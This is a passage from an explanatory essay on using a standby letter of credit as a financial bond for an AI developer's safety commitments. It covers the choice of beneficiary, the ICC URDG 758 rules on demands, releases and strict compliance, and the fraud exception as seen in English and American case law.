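The clearest failures were in the regulators' own offices. A regulator has to present the original letter to get paid, so EPA recommends keeping it somewhere like a fireproof safe. The 2005 report found that some states didn't. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Self-Insurance for Companies With Multiple Cleanup Liabilities Presents Financial and Environmental Risks* (2017) describes a multimillion-dollar instrument found in a stack of papers locked in a drawer in one EPA region. Of the 27 staff who answered a survey question about obstacles, 19 called insufficient training and expertise a moderate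 or extreme barrier to reviewing financial assurance. One region knew in October 2015 of 12 facilities without valid assurance, and seven still had none in December 2017.

EPA also kept poor records. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Significant Data Quality Deficiencies Impede EPA’s Ability to Ensure Companies Can Pay* (2016) reported that EPA's databases had no fields for automatically finding expired instruments. Staff knew of only one person in the permit office who could analyse the data in depth. EPA replied that many of the apparent gaps were errors in the records rather than missing money. The 2016 and 2017 reports were also mainly about self-insurance, which, unlike a letter of credit, doesn't renew automatically.

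T would have one letter to look after instead of hundreds, so it should be able to keep track of it. Motivating T to draw on the letter is harder. T loses nothing if it leaves D's $100 million alone, whereas a waste-site regulator has a strong reason to draw because taxpayers may have to pay for the clean-up if the site's owner disappears.

### Four possible beneficiaries

T could be a regulator, a professional trustee, a charity or a group of rival developers. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

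| Beneficiary | Would it demand when it should? | Might it demand when it should not? | Could D influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Unreliably, depending on staff and politics | Yes, if the government wants to put pressure on D | Yes, by lobbying |
| Professional trustee | Yes, if the contract leaves it no choice | Unlikely, as it gains nothing | Yes, if D chooses and pays it |
| Charity | Probably, if it can afford a lawsuit | Yes, if it keeps the money | Yes, through donations or access |
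| Rival developers | Perhaps not, if they have bonds of their own | Yes, to hurt a competitor | Yes, by threatening to retaliate |

A regulator has an advantage if it can make D hand over documents and answer questions. But the waste scheme shows that regulators can be lenient long before any demand arises. The 2005 report found that some states had let companies fund their trusts with the regulated company's own stock, which would presumably be worth little if the company failed. California's regulator has drawn criticism for not requiring enough security. Capital & Main's *Who Pays When Polluting Companies Shut Down* describes how, in 2016, the state had to direct $176.6 million to testing and cleaning up homes around a bankrupt battery recycler's plant.

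Requiring the regulator to draw, rather than merely allowing it to, might help a little. The waste regulator "may" draw after a site's owner fails to close the site. Under the underground storage tank rule in eCFR's *Drawing on financial assurance mechanisms*, the agency's director "shall require" the bank to pay the standby trust when listed conditions are met. A duty to draw leaves a regulator less room to do favours or to threaten a company it dislikes, but the regulator could still be slow to find that the conditions had been met.

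A professional trustee, such as a bank's trust department, would be good at following instructions but bad at judging AI safety. If the contract let it demand payment "where it considers that D has committed a serious breach", it would probably hire lawyers, worry about being sued and wait. It would be more dependable if the contract required it to demand payment whenever it received a specified document. It would still want D's business in future, which is a reason to pay its fees in advance and to have somebody other than D appoint it.

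A charity that works on AI safety would be more likely to notice a breach and to care about it. But if it stood to receive the $100 million, which could be many times its annual budget, even an honest charity might persuade itself that a doubtful breach was a clear one. The standby trust in the waste scheme largely removes this temptation, because the party that signs the demand never receives the money. A small charity might still hesitate to make a demand that D would fight in court, so the contract would have to cover its legal costs. D could also win the charity over with a grant or early access to D's models.

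Rival developers understand the technology best, but they would like to see D lose $100 million, so their demands are hard to trust. D would also be reluctant to show them the internal records that might prove a breach. If every developer posted a similar bond with its rivals as beneficiaries, the danger would probably be too few demands. A developer that called D's bond this year would expect D to call its own next year, so they might all decide not to call. The mutual insurer that Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose gives its members a better reason to police each other, because their own money is at stake when one of them causes a loss.

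It would also be hard to choose a voting rule for a group of rivals. If any one of them could demand payment, the most hostile would decide, and if all had to agree, the friendliest could block it. ICC's guide notes that the bank may ask a group of beneficiaries to appoint one agent or trustee to make demands and sign releases, so the rivals would probably need a trustee anyway.

For D's bond, the best of the four options is probably a professional trustee with a duty to demand payment and no claim on the money. The contract could give a named charity the right to sue the trustee if the trustee received a trigger document and did not demand payment. The charity would get its legal costs and none of the $100 million.

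### How the beneficiary can end the bond

Once the letter leaves the bank's control, it is irrevocable, even if its text doesn't say so (URDG article 4). D can't withdraw it after a change of management or a bad quarter. Article 11 prevents D and the bank from changing the terms without T's agreement. If the bank issues an amendment that cuts the sum from $100 million to $10 million and T says nothing, T can still demand $100 million. The bank must disregard any clause that makes the amendment take effect unless T objects by a certain date.

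T could still accept an amendment by accident. Suppose the same amendment also replaced Auditor A with Auditor B as the signer of the trigger document. If T then presented a demand with B's report attached, and the demand complied only with the new terms, T would have accepted the whole amendment, including the cut to $10 million, because the rules don't allow partial acceptance. EPA advises waste regulators to tell the bank whether they accept or reject an amendment as soon as it arrives, and T should do the same.

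The original terms also need checking, because they can let D shrink or end the bond without asking T. A letter can provide that its amount falls, or that it expires, when somebody presents a specified document. D can use such a term if it can write the document itself, for example a certificate that it has met its commitments. EPA tells regulators to confirm with the bank that the company has no power to draw on the letter or reduce it.

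None of this helps if T is on D's side. Under article 25, the letter ends when the bank receives T's signed release, even if nobody returns the original. A partial release reduces the sum in the same way. The bank doesn't need a reason and doesn't have to consult the public. D can't revoke the letter alone, but D and T can quickly end it by agreement, because irrevocability protects T as the beneficiary, not the people the bond is meant to reassure.

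The waste rules deal with this by letting the regulator return the letter for termination only when the owner has provided other financial assurance or the regulator has released the owner from the requirement. D and T could put similar limits in their contract. But the bank checks only T's signature, so a release that broke the contract would still end the letter. D would be the natural party to sue T over the breach, but would have little reason to, because the release benefits D.

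A better protection is for the letter itself to modify article 25 so that a release has no effect unless the watching charity also signs it. This doesn't make payment depend on proof of breach, so it seems unlikely to turn the promise into a suretyship. The charity would also have to sign any amendment, or D and T could first remove the signature requirement and then sign the release. The charity could refuse to sign even when D had a good reason to end the bond, such as a replacement letter from a stronger bank, but the contract could require it to sign in that case.

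A change of trustee could also let D get the letter cancelled. T may resign or close, and article 33 allows a transfer to a new beneficiary only if the letter states that it is "transferable", the bank consents, and T signs a statement that the new trustee has taken over T's rights and obligations under the contract. The new trustee then signs the demands and can sign a release. If D could choose T's successor, it could appoint a friendly one that would sign a release the next day, so the charity should also have to approve the successor.

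## How the bank examines a demand

Suppose T has received a trigger document and now has to demand D's $100 million from the bank. If T's papers are defective and the letter expires before T can correct them, T gets nothing. If the bank pays despite the defects, it may be unable to recover the money from D.

D's standby would probably be issued under ISP98, but this part of the invented example uses URDG 758 because it gives the bank a fixed number of days to examine a demand, which makes the steps easier to follow. The letter requires a demand, a supporting statement and an audit report. It expires on Friday 12 March 2027, and T delivers its papers on Monday 1 March.

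### Delivering the documents

Under article 14 of ICC's rules, T must deliver its papers by the expiry date to the office that issued the letter, unless the letter names another place. ICC's *URDG 758*, an article-by-article commentary, gives the example of a guarantee issued by the London branch of a Lebanese bank. The day before the guarantee expires, the beneficiary in Cairo learns that a courier needs at least 48 hours to reach London but only eight to reach the head office in Beirut. The beneficiary sends the demand to Beirut, and the bank should reject it.

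The rules have several other formal requirements:

- T must use paper unless the letter provides for electronic delivery.
- The papers must identify the letter, for example by its reference number. Until they do, the bank's time for examining them doesn't start.
- T's own documents must be in the language of the letter. The auditor's report can be in any language unless the letter says otherwise.
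- No document may bear a date later than the day T delivers it.
- The papers must be complete, or must say that more will follow.

The last requirement is easy to overlook. In another of ICC's examples, the buyer of a computer system sends a demand and a statement of breach but leaves out the expert's certificate that the guarantee requires, so the bank may reject the demand. If the buyer had written that the certificate would follow, the bank could not have rejected the demand as incomplete, and the buyer could have sent the certificate any time before the guarantee expired.

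T must also demand the correct amount, because a demand for too much fails completely. Suppose a beneficiary has already collected $35 million under a $50 million guarantee and then demands $20 million. The bank does not have to pay even the remaining $15 million until the beneficiary makes a new demand for the correct sum.

A demand also fails if the required documents value the breach at less than the amount demanded. ICC describes a beneficiary that demands €70,000 and attaches a surveyor's report valuing the breach at €50,000. T could easily face the same problem. If the audit report estimated that D's breach had caused $2 million of damage, the bank could refuse a demand for $100 million, even though D and T had agreed that T would receive the whole sum. The letter should therefore provide that figures in the audit report do not limit what T can demand.

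### The supporting statement

The supporting statement that article 15 requires can be short. ICC considers a very general description of the breach sufficient, such as "the works were not completed by the due date". T could write, "D did not restrict access to Model M as commitment 7 requires", and would not have to explain how it knows this.

The 1992 rules required the beneficiary to state both that the principal was in breach and what the breach was. Banks refused to pay some beneficiaries who described the breach but did not add the words "the principal is in breach". URDG 758 requires only a description of the breach.

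The requirement applies even if the guarantee doesn't mention it, so a demand under a guarantee payable "on first demand" still needs a supporting statement. Some parties have tried to remove the requirement with a clause saying the beneficiary need not prove default "in any way whatsoever", but ICC says this isn't clear enough. ISP98 has no such rule, so if D's letter adopted ISP98, the letter itself would have to require the statement.

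The statement gives D only a little protection, because T writes it. ICC argues that somebody willing to make an unjustified demand might still hesitate to sign a statement they know is false. This is fairly convincing for a professional trustee, whose business depends on its reputation, but less convincing for a rival developer that wants to hurt D. ICC adds that the parties can require further documents to corroborate the breach without turning the guarantee into one that requires proof. In D's letter, the audit report is the corroborating document.

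### Five business days

The bank decides "on the basis of a presentation alone" whether T's papers appear to comply. It does not call the auditor, check D's website or ask D whether T is right. If the audit report was forged but looked genuine when the bank examined it with proper care, D would normally still have to reimburse the bank.

The bank also disregards any document that the letter doesn't require. If T attached 300 pages of evidence, the bank would not have to read them, and a contradiction in them would not affect its decision.

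A vague requirement is easy to meet. If the letter asked for "an audit report" without specifying who must issue it or what it must contain, article 19 would oblige the bank to accept any document, signed or not, that appeared to serve the purpose of an audit report and did not conflict with the other papers.

The bank has five business days to examine the papers, not counting the day they arrive. T delivered on Monday 1 March, so the bank has until the end of Monday 8 March. If it decides sooner that the papers comply, it must pay without waiting for the period to end. The ICC chose a fixed period because banks disagreed about what counted as a "reasonable time". Its national committees preferred five days to three by 23 votes to eight. Many banks had reported taking seven to ten days.

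The bank must also promptly tell D about the demand, and ICC generally regards more than three business days as too slow. The bank does not have to tell D before it pays. Exporters' representatives wanted to be sure that banks could give notice before paying, but ICC did not want applicants to use the notice to get a court order against payment.

If the bank rejects the demand, article 24 requires it to send T a single notice saying so by the end of the fifth business day and listing every defect on which it relies. The bank can't later add a defect that it left out of the notice, and if it misses the deadline, it can't argue that the demand was defective at all. ICC applies this even to a demand that arrives without a supporting statement, so a bank that doesn't reject such a demand in time must pay even if the statement never arrives. If D's bank found a good objection but did not send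 its notice until Tuesday 9 March, it would owe T $100 million.

T may try again after a rejection, as long as the letter has not expired. If the bank rejected the demand on 8 March, T would have until 12 March to deliver corrected papers. If T waited until 12 March to make its first demand, the bank would still have five business days to examine it, but T could not correct any mistakes afterwards.

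The other rules are similar, with different time limits:

| Rules | How closely the documents must match | Time for the bank to examine them |
|---|---|---|
| URDG 758, articles 19 and 20 | Details need not be identical but must not conflict | Five business days |
| UCP 600, article 14 | Details need not be identical but must not conflict | Five banking days |
| ISP98 | They must match the letter, but need to be consistent with each other only as far as the letter requires | Up to three business days is acceptable, and more than seven is too long |
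| Uniform Commercial Code, section 5-108 | They must appear strictly to comply, as judged by banks' standard practice | A reasonable time, up to seven business days |

Under all four, a bank that gives notice too late loses the right to object. Section 5-108 makes exceptions for fraud, forgery and a letter that had already expired.

### How exact the documents must be

The classic English case on strict compliance is *Equitable Trust Company of New York v Dawson Partners Ltd* (1927). Dawson had bought vanilla beans from a seller in Batavia (now Jakarta), and its letter of credit required a certificate of quality from experts. The instructions went to Batavia by telegraph in a code that did not distinguish singular from plural, and the bank there paid on a certificate from one expert. The seller had shipped mostly rubbish. The House of Lords held that Dawson did not have to reimburse Equitable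 Trust. Lord Sumner said there was no room for documents "which are almost the same, or which will do just as well".

The decision protected the buyer, which had asked for more than one expert and did not have to prove that a second would have noticed the rubbish. D would have the same protection. If its letter called for a report signed by two auditors, the bank could not safely pay on a report signed by only one, however eminent.

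URDG 758 does not state the rule of strict compliance, but the ICC says the rule still applies. If a guarantee requires a document showing that goods were shipped by a certain date, a document showing shipment one day later is defective, even if the cargo arrives on time and nobody is harmed.

Under article 19 of the rules, details in the documents "need not be identical", but they must not conflict with each other or with the guarantee. The bank should accept "Ltd" for "Limited", a misspelling that leaves the meaning clear, or a missing comma. One document can also give more detail than another, for instance by calling the engineer who wrote a report "qualified" when the other omits the word.

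The bank should not accept an error that leaves it unsure what a document refers to. ICC's example is a serial number with two digits swapped. AI models often have version numbers, so T could make the same mistake. If its statement referred to model M-21 and the audit report to model M-12, the bank could not tell whether this was a typing error or the report was about a different model, and would probably refuse to pay. Under ISP98, the bank would compare the two documents only if the letter required it to, so the error might not matter.

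American law uses the strictest language. According to *Informality as a Bilateral Assurance Mechanism* (Katz, 2000), when lawyers revised Article 5 of the Uniform Commercial Code in the 1990s, the banking industry lobbied for a right to insist on strict compliance and a broad freedom to waive it. Bankers worried that a general duty of good faith would force them to treat every customer's defects alike, or to pay when documents were nearly right. The revised article also makes the loser of a dispute over the bank's duty to pay cover the winner's legal fees. This would help T if the bank refused to pay without a valid reason, but hurt T if T sued over defective documents.

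### Why buyers waive defects

Most sellers get paid even though their documents usually fail this strict standard. The best evidence comes from Mann's *The Role of Letters of Credit in Payment Transactions* (2000). In the summer of 1999, Mann visited five banks in the United States, one of them foreign, and collected data on 100 transactions at each. Half were imports, in which the bank's client was the buyer, and half were exports, in which the client was the seller. He recorded whether the documents complied, what was wrong with them and how the parties responded. He relied on the banks' own records to identify defects, and he interviewed ten bankers.

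Only 27% of the presentations complied, so in about 365 of the 500 transactions the seller had no right to payment when it first presented its documents. The buyer waived the defects and paid in full in all but one of those transactions.

Newer figures on compliance are similar. The introduction to UCP 600, which took effect in 2007, cites surveys from around 2003 in which banks rejected about 70% of first presentations.

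Mann concluded that the guarantee of payment could not fully explain why companies use letters of credit so widely, since most sellers failed to meet the conditions for payment. He accepted that the guarantee probably still mattered in some sales, such as those between companies with weak ties, but he thought letters of credit were valuable mainly as information. A bank knows its customer, so a distant seller can infer from the bank's willingness to issue the letter that the buyer is unlikely to withhold payment for a bad reason. In some countries, the letter also helps satisfy the authorities that the sale is genuine.

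Three law professors replied in the same issue of the journal, and each of them thought that the older explanation could survive Mann's data:

- Gillette (2000), in *Letters of Credit as Signals*, argued that buyers waive defects because the goods are usually fine. Once the bank has issued the letter, the seller looks to the bank for payment and has little reason to care about the buyer's reliability. He also doubted the interviews, since bankers could be expected to praise a product they sell.
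- Katz thought that buyers deliberately set strict terms that they did not plan to enforce. A seller that delivers good coffee can be careless with its paperwork because it expects a waiver. A seller that delivers bad coffee can't count on one. The seller can also protect itself against a dishonest buyer by taking the trouble to present perfect documents.
- Corré (2000), in *Reconciling the Old Theory and the New Evidence*, pointed out that a buyer who refuses a waiver still owes the price under the sales contract. Refusing may only delay payment and damage a useful relationship. He expected buyers to insist on strict terms when they had little future business to lose.

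The types of defects are consistent with the replies. Katz reports that almost 60% of the defects were technical and had little to do with the underlying bargain. Another 28% were substantive, but more than half of those were late or short shipments, which a buyer might not mind. According to Gillette, incorrect shipments made up only 4% of the defects.

All these reasons for waiving are much weaker for D. The coffee roaster in Hamburg waives a misspelling because it needs the bill of lading to collect its beans. D gets nothing for its $100 million, so it would probably welcome a misspelling. D and T may also have no further business together once the bond has paid out, which is when Corré would expect people to rely on strict terms. If the bank refused the demand, D might still owe T the money under their contract, but T would have to sue for it. Avoiding a lawsuit was one of the main reasons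 to use a letter of credit.

ICC's drafters noticed the same difference when they considered waivers for guarantees. A beneficiary who demands payment under a guarantee is accusing the applicant of a breach, so some of the people they consulted expected few applicants to help the beneficiary get paid by waiving defects. Others reported that applicants sometimes do, as part of a wider settlement or to protect a business relationship. D might waive a trivial error if it thought that avoiding payment on a technicality would look worse than paying, but saving $100 million would be a strong reason to accept the bad publicity.

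The bank would also be biased toward its customer. Gillette thinks that in close cases banks tend to call documents defective, because the customer can waive the defect but may complain if the bank pays too readily. A large AI company would be a valuable customer, and T might never deal with the bank again.

However, T's papers should be defective much less often than those in Mann's study. His data cover trade credits, not standbys, and a trade credit can require papers from a carrier, an insurer and others, and these papers all have to agree with one another. ICC says that the beneficiary of a guarantee often has to present only the demand and the supporting statement. D's letter adds only the audit report. T could reduce the risk further by having the exact text of the demand and statement attached to the letter, paying a specialist to check the papers, and delivering them early enough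 to correct any defects.

### Conditions the bank disregards

D might want its letter to be payable only "if D deploys an unsafe model". This is a non-documentary condition, because the letter names no document that would show whether it has been met. Article 7 of URDG 758 requires the bank to disregard such a condition. UCP 600, ISP98 and section 5-108 have similar rules.

D added the condition to make payment harder, but the bank would ignore it and pay on the other documents. If the letter required no audit report, T could collect $100 million by presenting only a demand and its own statement.

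A carelessly worded condition could remove D's protection, but it could also make the bond nearly useless to T. ICC gives the example of a guarantee payable if goods "have not been shipped" by a certain date, with no document to prove it. The bank should ignore the condition, but ICC accepts that somebody could argue that the whole promise is really a suretyship, payable only on actual default. T might then have to prove in court that the model was unsafe.

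A condition that mentions a document is still non-documentary unless the beneficiary has to present that document to the bank. If a letter is payable "if an auditor publishes a finding of breach", the bank would ignore the condition because it would have to search for the finding itself. The bank can check the finding if the letter is instead payable "on presentation of" it. The bank would also ignore a requirement that T first send D a copy of the finding, because ICC treats delivery to anyone other than the bank as a non-documentary condition.

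Early drafts of ICC's URDG 758 would have let either side prove a condition with any relevant document, even one that the guarantee did not mention. The drafters dropped this rule because the parties would write their own evidence. For instance, if a guarantee expired "upon delivery of the works", the contractor could have ended it by writing a note saying that it had delivered.

A non-documentary condition can still matter if a required document contradicts it. ICC's example is a guarantee that refers to a sale of red shirts and requires a surveyor's report. The beneficiary doesn't have to prove that the shirts are red, but if the report describes green shirts, the bank should reject the demand. Likewise, the bank would ignore the words "if D deploys an unsafe model", but it should refuse to pay if the audit report stated that the model was safe.

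Article 7 makes two exceptions. The first is for conditions that the bank can check in its own records, which the rules define narrowly as records of payments into and out of accounts at the bank that it can link to the guarantee. This could cover a few safety commitments. If D had promised to put $20 million a year (an invented figure) into a research account at the issuing bank, with each payment quoting the letter's reference number, the bank could check whether the money had arrived, though not whether D had tested a model. The second exception is for conditions that the bank can check against an index named in the guarantee.

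### A payment to the wrong bank

An English court considered both article 7 and the rejection notice in *Técnicas Reunidas v Korea Development Bank* (2020). Técnicas Reunidas had hired Sungchang as a subcontractor for electrical and mechanical work on a gas project in Saudi Arabia and paid it part of the price in advance. Korea Development Bank guaranteed the advance under URDG 758. Técnicas later terminated the subcontract and demanded payment from the bank, alleging among other things that Sungchang had abandoned the site.

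The bank refused the demand because the guarantee allowed a claim only if the advance had reached a numbered account "held with HSBC Bank". The money had gone to an account with the right number, but at the Saudi British Bank, of which HSBC owned 40%.

CMS Law-Now, whose firm acted for Técnicas, reports three findings:

1. The guarantee really meant the account at the Saudi British Bank. HSBC had no retail bank in Saudi Arabia and no account with that number. This was enough to decide the case.
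2. The condition about the account was non-documentary, because the guarantee did not require any document to show where the money had gone. Under article 7 the bank should have disregarded it.
3. The bank's rejection came too late. Técnicas had delivered its demand in person, but the bank sent the rejection to BNP Paribas, which had originally passed on the guarantee. Técnicas received it the next day, after the five business days had ended. Article 24 requires notice to the party that presented the demand, so the bank had lost its objection.

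The court ordered the bank to pay the full £8.2 million plus interest and costs. Atkin Chambers' *Tecnicas Reunidas Saudia for Services and Contracting Co Ltd*, by the winning side's barristers, notes that the case took only 21 days from claim to judgment. A beneficiary with good documents can evidently enforce its rights quickly, at least in England.

The second and third findings carry less weight than the first because the judge did not need them to reach his decision. Addleshaw Goddard's *Making a demand only to guarantee a pound of flesh* describes his most useful remarks as obiter, so they do not bind later courts. Both findings do, however, follow the plain wording of the rules.

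Without URDG 758, the result on the second point might have been different. CMS cites earlier English cases suggesting that a court may read a documentary requirement into such a condition, so that the beneficiary has to confirm in its demand that the condition has been met. The judge pointed out that article 7 would never apply if courts always did this. D and T should avoid the question by naming a document for every condition.

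### Could a safety rating be an index?

Several organisations score AI companies on their safety practices, and Reti and Weil's catastrophe bond would use such an index to set the interest a developer pays. D's letter could perhaps use one too, for example by becoming payable if D's score fell below 40 out of 100 (an invented threshold). The bank would look up the score, and T would not have to present a report.

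The rules do not define "index", and article 7 does not limit the word to prices. A safety score is a published number that a bank can compare with a threshold as easily as it can look up the price of copper. If the letter named the publisher and the exact score to use, the bank would not have to judge safety.

But the ICC commentary's examples are all price indices, such as a retail price index or a commodity index, and they adjust the amount of a guarantee rather than determine whether the beneficiary gets paid. ISP98 mentions published indices only as a way to determine amounts, such as interest. A price index also follows a set formula, while a safety score depends on the opinions of a few reviewers, who may change their method from year to year or stop publishing. A bank's lawyers would probably object to paying $100 million on the basis of such a score, and if a court decided that the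 score was not an index, the bank would have to disregard the condition.

Using a score to change the size of the bond would be easier to defend. Article 13 expressly allows an index to raise or lower the amount of a guarantee, so D's letter could start at $100 million and rise to $150 million if the score fell below the threshold. A score could not end the letter in the same way, because an expiry event must, by definition, be shown by a document or the bank's own records.

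If D and T wanted payment to depend on a score, the letter could require T to present a printout of the published page showing it. The bank would then compare the printout with the letter, and nobody would have to decide what counts as an index.

### "Independent" auditors

Under article 3(f), if a guarantee uses words such as "independent", "qualified", "competent" or "first class" to describe who issues a document, anyone except the applicant and the beneficiary may issue it. If D and T require an audit report from "a qualified independent auditor", that wording therefore excludes only the applicant and the beneficiary. The bank cannot investigate an auditor's independence, so under the rules it does not check whether the auditor fits the description.

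The bank would have to reject a report by D or T, but it would accept one from T's sister organisation, D's largest investor or a firm registered the week before. If T wanted to collect on a weak case, it could ask a friendly organisation to write the finding.

D could abuse the phrase as well. Suppose the letter's amount could fall to $10 million when "an independent auditor" certified that D had met its commitments for a year. Article 3(f) would bar D, but not D's parent company, from signing the certificate. If the parent had instructed the bank to issue the letter, it would be the "instructing party", which the article does not exclude. ICC knows about this gap and expects it to cause trouble very rarely, since parent companies are seldom surveyors or engineers. But an AI company's parent could easily employ people who audit AI systems.

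UCP 600 gives even less protection because its version of the rule excludes only the beneficiary. Under a letter that adopted UCP 600, D could sign the "independent" certificate itself. The ICC added the applicant to the exclusion in URDG 758 for this reason. Under any of the rules, it is safer to name the auditing firm in the letter, since a bank can check a name.

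## When courts stop payment for fraud

A bank that looks only at documents will pay a beneficiary who forges them well. If the coffee exporter in Santos ships sacks of gravel and presents a false bill of lading, the bank pays, and the roaster in Hamburg has to reimburse it and then try to recover the money from an exporter who has probably disappeared. Under the fraud exception, the main limit on the independence principle, most legal systems let a court stop such a payment if the applicant can prove the fraud in time.

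Buckley and Gao, in *The Development of the Fraud Rule in Letter of Credit Law*, give three reasons for the fraud exception. First, it narrows the loophole for fraud created by separating the documents from the facts. Second, the public has an interest in discouraging fraud. Third, applicants would lose faith in letters of credit if nothing could stop a dishonest beneficiary, since suing someone who has run off with the money rarely helps.

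The idea that fraud can excuse payment is older than the modern letter of credit. In the English case *Pillans v Van Mierop* (1765), Lord Mansfield remarked that fraud would have released a merchant house from its written promise to pay, though he found none. But for a long time courts reached the same result on other grounds. In 1919 a New York court stopped payment for walnuts that the seller had shipped late under a false date, reasoning that the buyer had never authorised payment for a late shipment.

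### Rubbish instead of bristles

The modern exception comes from *Sztejn v J. Henry Schroder Banking Corp*, a 1941 New York decision. A New York buyer had ordered bristles from a seller in India. The buyer said the seller had shipped rubbish and obtained documents describing it as bristles. He warned the bank, but it intended to pay because the documents were in order, so he asked the court to forbid payment.

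The bank applied to have the claim dismissed, so Judge Shientag had to assume that the buyer's story was true, and on that assumption he let the claim go ahead. He accepted that banks should stay out of disputes about the quality of goods, but thought the case was different when a seller had deliberately shipped no bristles and the bank knew this before paying. In that situation, he wrote, the independence principle should not "be extended to protect the unscrupulous seller".

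A year later the same judge refused to extend the exception to a case where nobody claimed that the goods were missing or defective. Flint (2019), in *Fraud, Letters of Credit, and the Uniform Commercial Code*, concludes that the exception originally covered only a beneficiary who had not performed at all but still presented documents that matched the letter of credit.

### A falsified shipping date

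The seller was the alleged cheat in *Sztejn*, but in *United City Merchants v Royal Bank of Canada* (decided in 1982 and usually cited by its 1983 report), the House of Lords dealt with an honest seller and a dishonest third party. An English company, Glass Fibres, had sold equipment to a buyer in Peru, and Royal Bank of Canada had added its own promise to a Peruvian bank's letter of credit. The goods left late. According to Quimbee's *United City Merchants (Investments) v. Royal Bank of Canada*, a shipping agent acting on his own put a false date, 15 December, on the bill of lading. Royal Bank discovered this and refused to pay.

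The House of Lords held that the false date did not excuse the bank from paying, because Glass Fibres had not known about it. Lord Diplock limited the fraud exception to a seller who fraudulently presents documents containing material statements "that to his knowledge are untrue".

Lord Diplock based the exception on the maxim *ex turpi causa non oritur actio*, which he translated as "fraud unravels all". Hwaidi, in *Four Uncertainties around the Fraud Exception in Documentary Letters of Credit*, calls the translation an error. The maxim means that a court won't help people whose claims rest on their own wrongdoing. That fits the result, because the seller, Glass Fibres, had done nothing wrong. If fraud unravelled everything, the agent's lie would have defeated the claim no matter what the seller knew.

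This case matters a great deal for a safety bond. T's demand depends on an audit report, and somebody other than T writes it.

### The American test

In the United States, the fraud exception is in section 5-109 of the Uniform Commercial Code. An earlier version let courts stop payment for "fraud in the transaction" but didn't define it, and Flint describes four standards that courts applied. An American Bar Association task force appointed in 1986 concluded that trial judges were issuing too many injunctions. The 1995 revision therefore required the fraud to be "material" and set out what judges must find before they intervene.

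The text, as printed in the New York State Senate's *Fraud and forgery* (2014), covers cases where a required document is "forged or materially fraudulent" and cases where payment "would facilitate a material fraud by the beneficiary" on the bank or the applicant. In either case the bank may pay or refuse, as long as it acts in good faith, which here means only honesty.

Banks have good reason to pay. According to the comment in the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Fraud and forgery* (1996), a bank that refuses has to prove the fraud, and it is liable to the beneficiary if the court finds some lesser wrongdoing. A bank that pays honestly can normally recover the money from the applicant. An applicant that wants to be sure of stopping payment therefore needs an injunction, and a court may grant one only if it finds that:

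1. no rule protecting a payment obligation that the bank has already accepted forbids the order;
2. the beneficiary, the bank and certain other banks are adequately protected against any loss the order might cause them;
3. the applicant meets the state's ordinary conditions for an injunction;
4. the applicant is more likely than not to prove forgery or material fraud, and the party demanding payment isn't one of those the section protects.

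The protected parties are mostly banks and investors that have relied on the letter, and T is not one of them. If a second bank had confirmed D's letter and honestly paid T, D's bank would have to reimburse the second bank even if the audit report was forged.

The official comment explains "material" with an order for 1,000 barrels of salad oil. A seller who delivers 998 barrels and invoices for 1,000 has not committed material fraud, but one who knowingly delivers five and invoices for 1,000 has. The example is hard to apply to a standby, where the beneficiary delivers nothing. The task force had suggested asking whether a demand on a standby had "no colorable basis whatsoever", meaning not even an arguable one.

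The third finding might be harder for D to get than the fourth. American courts usually want to see harm that money can't repair later. If T is solvent and in the same country, a judge could reasonably tell D to let the bank pay and then sue T. D would have a stronger case if T's trust were about to spend the money on grants.

The Code also makes that later lawsuit easier. Under section 5-110, when a beneficiary is paid, it automatically warrants to the applicant that there was no forgery or material fraud and that the demand did not violate their agreement. Flint notes that the second warranty typically matters for standbys. Courts have allowed claims on these warranties where the applicant and beneficiary had no contract.

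### Proving dishonesty in England

An English court looks at what the beneficiary believed. The Privy Council's *Alternative Power Solution Limited v Central Electricity Board and another* (2014), an appeal from Mauritius, gives the fullest recent account of the test for an injunction. The Central Electricity Board had bought 660,000 energy-saving light bulbs for about $764,000. Its contract allowed it to inspect the bulbs before they left China, but the letter of credit did not require an inspection certificate. After the bank issued the letter, the Board asked to add that requirement, and the seller refused.

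The seller's representative then told a court that the bulbs would not leave before an inspection. They had left two days earlier, though he said he had not known this. The courts in Mauritius saw this as part of a fraud and stopped payment. The Privy Council overturned the injunction. Nobody had suggested that the seller's documents were forged or contained a deliberate lie.

An applicant for a temporary injunction in England usually has to show only that there is a serious issue to be tried and that the balance of convenience favours an order. To stop a bank paying under a letter of credit, the applicant must clearly establish that "the only realistic inference" is that the beneficiary could not honestly have believed in its demand, and that the bank was aware of the fraud. The standard is higher partly because even a short injunction can damage a bank's reputation for paying, and partly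 because, if the bank knows about a fraud, the applicant should be able to show it clearly early on.

D could easily end up in the Electricity Board's position. If D wanted a safeguard, such as a right to comment on the auditor's draft, but left it out of the letter, it could not expect a court to add it later by ruling T's demand fraudulent.

The honest-belief test also applies when a beneficiary sues a bank that has refused to pay. In *National Infrastructure Development v Banco Santander* (2017), the Trinidad government's company, NIDCO, had ended its highway contract with a Brazilian builder and demanded about $38 million under four standbys. Each demand had to state that the amount was "due and owing to us by the Contractor", according to Druces' *Standby letters of credit*. Santander argued that nothing could be due until the arbitrators had decided the dispute, and that NIDCO had made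 the statement recklessly.

The Court of Appeal ordered Santander to pay. Fenwick Elliott's *A Yellow Book Tale*, by the solicitors who acted for NIDCO, reports that the trial judge had used a slightly wrong test. Because NIDCO wanted judgment without a trial, Santander only had to show a "real prospect" of establishing that dishonesty was the only realistic inference. Santander failed even this easier test. Lord Justice Longmore accepted that lawyers could debate whether damages for abandoning a project were already "due and owing", but thought it "borders on the absurd" to infer dishonesty because businesspeople had not had that debate.

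Santander also had an order from a Brazilian court forbidding it to pay, but this didn't help it either. In a related case, a judge had pointed out that such orders would become common if applicants could defeat letters of credit by going to their home courts. D could not expect to block payment under an English-law letter by getting an injunction from a friendlier court abroad.

The day before it decided NIDCO, the same court protected another beneficiary in *Petrosaudi v Novo Banco*. Petrosaudi had drilled for a Venezuelan state oil company, and its general counsel certified that the oil company was "obligated" to pay. 7KBW's *[2017] EWCA Civ 9* reports that the demand was for $129.8 million. The trial judge found the certificate false and the lawyer dishonest, but the Court of Appeal reversed both findings. Fenwick Elliott notes that the appeal judges felt "some disquiet" about calling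 a lawyer fraudulent for reading the contract differently.

These decisions should reassure T, because safety frameworks contain many phrases, such as "appropriate safeguards", that honest people can read differently. *Petrosaudi* is less reassuring for whoever signs T's supporting statement, because a court found the general counsel fraudulent and an appeal cleared him only about four months later. A cautious trustee might well hesitate to sign unless the auditor's finding was very clear.

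### The Iranian standbys

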